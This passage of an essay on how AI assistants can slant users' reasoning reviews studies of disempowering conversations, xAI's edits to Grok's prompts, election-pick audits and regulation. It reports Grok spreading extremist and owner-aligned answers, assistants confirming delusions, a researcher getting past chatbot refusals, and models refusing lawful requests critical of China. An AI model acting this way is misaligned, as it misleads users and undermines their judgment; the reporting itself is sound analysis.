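A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives the approximate rates:

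| What the assistant could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions to it, across areas of life |

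These rates are low, but they are averages over all conversations, about 40% of which involved software. About 5% of conversations on society and culture, and about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. In some conversations about values, Claude judged public figures and institutions, and users accepted its judgments without question.

The rates are also per conversation, not per user. A user who has ten conversations a week has 520 a year. If severe distortion of value judgments occurred at random in 1 in 2,100 conversations, she would have about a 22% chance of experiencing it at least once in a year (1 − (1 − 1/2,100)^520). The same vulnerable people probably account for many of the cases, so the share of users affected could be much smaller. Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations, so their data can't show how large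 that share is.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as minimums, since few people come back to tell an assistant that they regret taking its advice.

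Anthropic stresses that users asked Claude what to do or who was right, and that Claude answered without pushing them in a particular direction. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. People who later regretted acting on Claude's advice rated it lower, but those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated it well. User satisfaction is therefore no evidence that an assistant has left the user's judgment intact.

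The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say whether the rise came from changes in the assistant, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings.

This study doesn't measure erosion. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference itself as disempowering, so they wouldn't classify a person who believes whatever Claude says, with no reason to trust it, as disempowered if the answers were accurate and fitted her values. Their method would also have trouble detecting the slanted summary Ana received. She would ask a normal question and get a calm, plausible answer, and the model rating the conversation might not detect that the arbitration panel deserved more space. If the assistant and the rating model came from the same firm, they might have the same slant.

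The ratings are also less precise than they sound. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so "none" and "mild" count as agreeing. The study covers one assistant, whose users write a lot of software. An assistant used mainly for companionship or advice could have much higher rates.

### Noticing a slant and leaving

Most people who use chatbots for news are fairly well placed to notice a slant because they still follow the news elsewhere. People who follow the news most closely are more than twice as likely to use chatbots for it as people who check it once a day (18% against 7%). People on the far left (16%) and far right (15%) also use them more than average. Both groups may quickly notice a slant against their side but miss one in its favour.

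This protection could weaken. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use news sites less as a result, and search engines even less. If Ana's assistant gradually replaces her newspaper, she will lose the source most likely to mention the arbitration panel, though she might not see the change as a loss and a survey might not record it as one.

ChatGPT's share of users fell from more than half in January to 46.4% in May, and InternetUA reports that people are increasingly willing to move between assistants. This is good evidence that many users can switch. But those who lost trust in ChatGPT over the defence contract had read about it in the news, and users get no such notice when an answer is slanted. The three largest assistants also all belong to American firms, so a user in Nairobi who switched among them would still be within the US government's reach.

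In Cuba, Belarus and other places where American services face restrictions, people may have few other assistants to switch to. In Africa, where Microsoft (2026) attributes part of DeepSeek's growth to partnerships with Huawei, users could in principle install a rival app. A single firm's logs can't show how many people do this or whether they ask both assistants the same political question, so researchers would need volunteers who let them record conversations across several assistants.

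## Cases of controllers changing assistants and governments responding

The clearest evidence that a firm has rewritten an assistant's politics comes from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and also replies publicly to people who tag it on X, Musk's social network. Its record in 2025 bears on whether somebody can alter how a user reasons without her noticing, and whether she can reach anyone able to hold the controller to account.

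### A night-time edit in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the system prompt behind Grok's replies on X in a way that, the company later said, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". People who asked about video games or the streaming service Max then got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government strongly denies (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2025). Elon Musk, xAI's founder, was born in South Africa and has made similar claims for years.

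Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and off topic. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly the same points, so she concluded that someone had hard-coded them.

The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then late on Thursday blamed the replies on an unauthorised change by an employee who had got round its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop staff from editing them without review.

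xAI had given a similar explanation in February. PolitiFact reports that X users had discovered an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking.

If xAI's account is true, one employee could, without permission, change what Grok told everyone on X. Philosophers who worry about unused power usually have a firm or a state in mind, but here anyone with the right login had that power too.

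Golbeck thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake, because the topic came up far more often than intended. Someone more careful would have limited the instruction to questions about South Africa. People asking those questions would have received an answer on the subject they had raised, and few would have suspected anything. An instruction to reassure voters about arbitration panels would be similarly hard to notice if it applied only to questions about the treaty.

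### Two weeks in July 2025

In June 2025, Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The answer was correct, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes.

| Date | Event |
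|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 5–6 July | New lines in the system prompt tell Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update brings back a discarded set of instructions |
| Tuesday 8 July | Grok praises Hitler, calls itself "MechaHitler" and posts stereotypes about Jews. xAI switches off its replies after the update has run for 16 hours, and removes the "politically incorrect" line |
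| Friday 11 July | xAI apologises and publishes an explanation |
| Tuesday 15 July | xAI restores a prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

Some people had noticed the weekend's changes before the worst posts spread. On Tuesday morning Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right. The chatbot had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

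xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blamed the discarded instructions and not the weekend's edits. Its engineers had to run experiments to find which lines had caused the trouble. They settled on three, including one that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, so that it echoed extremists who wrote to it. Musk had earlier said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both accounts make the episode an accident, and nobody outside the company could check either of them.

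xAI admitted another fault on 15 July in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. When users asked the new Grok 4 model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI added a line telling it to rely on independent analysis. According to the company, nobody had instructed Grok to agree with its owner. Slant towards a controller may therefore need no order from the controller, and a search for one would find nothing.

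### Quieter changes

Grok's Nazi posts lasted less than a day. The New York Times tested for more gradual changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from a survey organisation under different system prompts that xAI had used. FlowingData (2025) quotes the finding that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about the economy and government. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left.

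The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok's answer to whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 changed with its prompt. Under the prompt from 16 May, Grok wouldn't say. Under the prompt from 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version sold to businesses, which didn't have these instructions, gave more neutral answers, much like ChatGPT's.

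Musk sometimes announced such changes. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and that Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

The Times's test is better evidence about control than the scandal. The newspaper asked the same questions under different prompts, so the prompt probably caused most of the difference. The test also shows that prompts control answers only crudely, since xAI can hardly have wanted a third of the answers to move left. Controlling whether a summary mentions a single fact, such as the arbitration panel, should be easier than controlling an assistant's general outlook.

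### Cases from 2026

In October 2026, the firm Convovo and Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections, and insisted on one name for each race. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

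The researchers ran the test through the developer interface. The consumer apps declined to choose, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect normal use. But Parikh got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts and saw similar choices, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

The two models' leans seem to have different sources. Without web search, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 24 of 30 races, picked one Republican and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three, so its Republican picks depended on what it found in its searches. It cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. The researchers also found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (very roughly 900 words) that they could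 neither see nor remove. These may have been hidden instructions.

A lean that depends on search can change overnight, whereas one built into the model usually takes further training to remove. The study doesn't show that anyone chose either lean. Musk has spent more than $445 million on Republican candidates, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, gave to Democrats for years, but these donations show only what each of them might prefer.

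On or around 2 February 2026, Google's AI stopped writing summaries and began returning bare lists of links, according to States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how well AI systems answer voters' questions. The change seemed more pronounced for election questions than for others. It may have been sensible, since links send voters to sources, but the lists didn't consistently direct them to official state websites.

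The researchers noticed the change because they were already asking the same questions repeatedly. A voter who asked once would have had nothing to compare the answer with. When the researchers asked Google's AI to explain the change, it mentioned accuracy, but this was only the assistant's account of Google's reasons.

### How common such changes are

These cases show that controllers can change an assistant's political answers within hours, and that at least one has done so repeatedly. They provide very little evidence of how often this happens. The OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025), for example, is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, which can include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

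Suppose outsiders notice nine in ten crude edits to assistants and one in a hundred careful ones. If firms made ten crude edits and no careful ones, the public would know of about nine cases. If they also made ninety careful edits, the public would know of about ten, so the record would look almost the same.

Grok is also unusual because its owner makes his political complaints about it in public and many of its replies are public. Other firms may interfere less, or their interference may just be harder to see.

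### What states require assistants to say

China's rules are the most direct. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require assistants offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Among other things, they forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that undermines national unity. They don't legally govern what users in other countries read.

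Audits outside China have found DeepSeek's answers slanted on Chinese subjects, sometimes even when an American company ran the model. When a firm trains one model for every market, users abroad get a model shaped by its home market's requirements.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and stay ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. The order binds only firms that sell to the government. Such a firm could make a separate version for officials, which would change nothing for Ana. But it might find it cheaper to adjust the one model that everybody uses, and then American procurement rules would affect the answers she gets.

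In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, went further and proposed a policy statement about private customers. The commission is concerned that firms may train models to "surreptitiously" distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, objects that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical and that its standard, consumers' "reasonable expectations", is vague.

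This proposal could help a foreigner. Since 2006, American law has let the commission act on deception of consumers abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. A secret instruction to play down the arbitration clause might qualify. But Ana can only file a complaint, which the commission can choose not to pursue, and it would be unlikely to sue a firm for slanting answers in favour of a treaty that the American government wants.

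Calvert thinks the Oversight Board found a better-documented problem. The models it tested refused 45% of requests for material critical of China's authorities, although the requests came from Australia. The Board gives the example of people planning a protest in Brisbane against events in China or Saudi Arabia, which would be legal, but the models might be less willing to help with the materials. The Board wants firms to disclose government requests that affect a model's output and explain how they responded. Users would then know which answers to doubt if a government request caused the refusals, but not if the training text did.

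### Bans and lost access

Governments have also restricted foreign assistants, usually because of how they handle data rather than what they say. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the companies behind it told the authority that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them.

South Korea's regulator got further. It investigated DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without proper safeguards (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 and returned to Korean app stores in April with a revised privacy policy. A medium-sized country with a law to enforce and a market that the firm wants can therefore make a foreign controller change its conduct, though neither case changed what DeepSeek says about Taiwan.

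Turkey did act over content in July 2025, when it blocked some access to Grok after the assistant produced insults about President Erdoğan. Poland responded to the same episode by preparing to report xAI to the European Commission. A complaint to a regulator may give users some power over a controller. A block ends the controller's power by removing the assistant, which in a country like Timur's may be the only source that criticises the government.

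The controller's own government can cut off access too. An opinion article in The New Republic complains that the Trump administration cut the entire federal government off from Anthropic, the one AI company that refused a Pentagon demand. The action concerned American agencies, so it did not by itself take Anthropic's assistant, Claude, away from users in other countries. But it showed that Washington will punish an AI firm that defies it, which may make firms quicker to agree to later demands.

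Haefner (2026) warns in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* that too many executives choose AI models without asking who ultimately controls them. Losing access to an assistant is at least obvious, and it harms a person's thinking mainly if she can no longer manage without the tool.

### National models

A country whose citizens can't hold a foreign firm to account could build its own assistant. Singapore's government has developed SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. Yew and colleagues cite claims that it handles Indonesian languages better than leading corporate models do. This is evidence that a domestic model can reduce one harm, the poor service that foreign firms give speakers of small languages, but it doesn't show that citizens can challenge what the model says.

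One version of SEA-LION starts from Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore holds its own copy, so Alibaba can't change it overnight. But Alibaba chose Qwen's training text and shaped its answers under Chinese rules. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore’s Qwen-based SEA-LION variant*, says such projects "import a Chinese state layer by default". The essay is a weak source, because Claude wrote it and Claude's maker competes with Alibaba. The worry is still reasonable, since another Qwen model scored 0 out of 10 on Ko's questions about Taiwan. Further training in Singapore may have removed some of this influence, and anyone could find out by asking both models the same questions.

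South Korea's case for a national model shows a different danger: such a model could omit a foreign claim that the government rejects. GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contradicting the South Korean government's position, and Yew and colleagues report that this answer spurred efforts to build Korean models. Japan does claim the islands, so a Korean whose model omits this will know less about the dispute than one who uses GPT-4, whichever country has the better claim.

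A government can also own something without fully controlling it. Yew and colleagues compare "sovereign AI" products with the concessions that gave British and American oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The governments there were formally sovereign, but the companies controlled the oil. A ministry that buys a "sovereign" language model or cloud service today may likewise depend on the seller for updates. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies extracted a resource while AI companies offer to supply one.

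Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, proposes a better test than ownership. The test, *authoritative corrigibility*, is whether evidence of a fault can reach a body with the power to demand a response and enforce a correction. Tran also asks whether a workable alternative remains, since a state that has built its services on one supplier may have to rewrite its software, move its data and retrain its staff before it can leave.

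Tran reviewed 72 sources on AI sovereignty and compared the United States, China and France. The international indicators he examined measure resources such as research and infrastructure, but largely not the correction of mistakes. So although a national model could make the controller answerable to someone Ana can reach, there is little evidence yet that any has. That would require something like an ombudsman who could order changes, and a government that accepted them even when they were embarrassing.

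### Models that anyone can download

When a firm releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that make up the trained model so that others can run it themselves. China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026) praises Chinese developers for releasing models that organisations can inspect, modify and operate locally. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in the spread of these models, but it is true that organisations can use them in these ways.

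A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it, so another party cannot use it to alter how she reasons without her noticing. If Ana ran the treaty through the same copy in May and in September, another party's edits in between could not affect the answers she got. Someone who uses an app built on an open model benefits less, because whoever runs the app can change its instructions.

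People can't detect a slant by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model, so they still have to ask it questions and compare the answers, although with their own copy they can do so in private and as often as they like. The two audits of DeepSeek-R1 on American servers reached different conclusions about how much slant remained, so moving a model to another computer doesn't reliably remove it. A copy that isn't updated also lacks information about events after its training, which matters in a referendum campaign unless it can search the web.

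### Published instructions

xAI's promise to publish its prompts is the best available test of disclosure. xAI's page on GitHub offers a public collection of prompts for the assistant and for the bot on X. It has had real uses. Reporters could quote the new lines of July 2025 within days, and the Times could rerun old versions of Grok because it had their instructions. Without them, nobody outside could have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

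But the collection was incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that one of the lines xAI blamed for the Nazi posts, an instruction not to fear offending the politically correct, was missing from the published history. He urged xAI to publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. The unseen text that the Convovo researchers found 15 months later suggests that the collection may still be incomplete.

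Disclosure would help users notice that a controller is insincere, if somebody reads what the firm publishes. Ana won't read it herself, but a journalist might, and a warning would then reach her through the newspaper. Disclosure can't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, or reveal a slant that came from training. An inspector would need access to the firm's systems to check for these problems.

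### Rights and European law

Sitra, a Finnish public fund that studies the country's future, has proposed a list of rights. Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, adapt four of them from the media scholar Hannu Nieminen:

- access to relevant and truthful information about AI
- the skills to understand it
- a say in the decisions that shape it
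- freedom from coercion or manipulation by those with the most power over knowledge

They worry about an "epistemic elite" who understand a technology well enough to decide its direction while everyone else lives with the results. The second right would help people notice a faulty answer, and the third would give them some influence over controllers.

As worded, though, the rights concern what people know and think about AI. Ana's problem is what an AI tells her about a treaty, so Nieminen's original idea, that information and understanding are basic civic rights, fits her case better. In autumn 2025, Sitra began an experiment in which citizens write a code of conduct for AI. It may show whether ordinary people can agree on such rules, though a foreign firm would still be free to ignore them.

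Two relevant EU laws already carry penalties. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to some of their data. CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), a policy brief from a research centre in Prague, argues that both laws fail to address what assistants do. The AI Act's ban focuses on subliminal and purposeful manipulation, while an assistant can mislead through many small, personalised influences that nobody planned.

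CETEP would widen the definition to include *careless influence*, which pursues a goal without regard for whether it gives people reasons. The wider definition would cover a slant like the one in Ana's summary without proof of intent, which outsiders can rarely obtain. But it would also cover most advertising and election leaflets, and a regulator who could punish carelessness in political answers would have a good deal of power over what assistants say about the government.

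The brief also recommends more teaching about how AI produces its answers and how to judge evidence. This has some experimental support, since a short warning halved the persuasive effect of a conversation in Orchinik and Rand's study. However, warnings given to users of writing assistants had no effect.

CETEP's most useful proposal for Ana may be to fund *sockpuppet* audits, in which researchers create fake users and record what a service shows them. Researchers using this method on TikTok found that minors still received highly personalised commercial content, which fell outside the legal definition of advertising. Sockpuppet audits of assistants could answer the complaint that auditors ask single questions with no history. Researchers could create a hundred fake undecided voters, give each of them a long conversation and saved notes about arbitration panels, and ask about the treaty every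 day until the vote. If the assistant were edited in the last week, they would see the change soon afterwards.

Such tests are expensive, and their results go out of date quickly. Services also detect and block fake accounts. A legal right of access would avoid these problems only if regulators enforced it. CETEP reports that some platforms have delayed or blocked researchers who already have such a right, and it wants binding deadlines and fines. It is also unclear how far the Digital Services Act covers assistants, since lawmakers wrote it for platforms and search engines.
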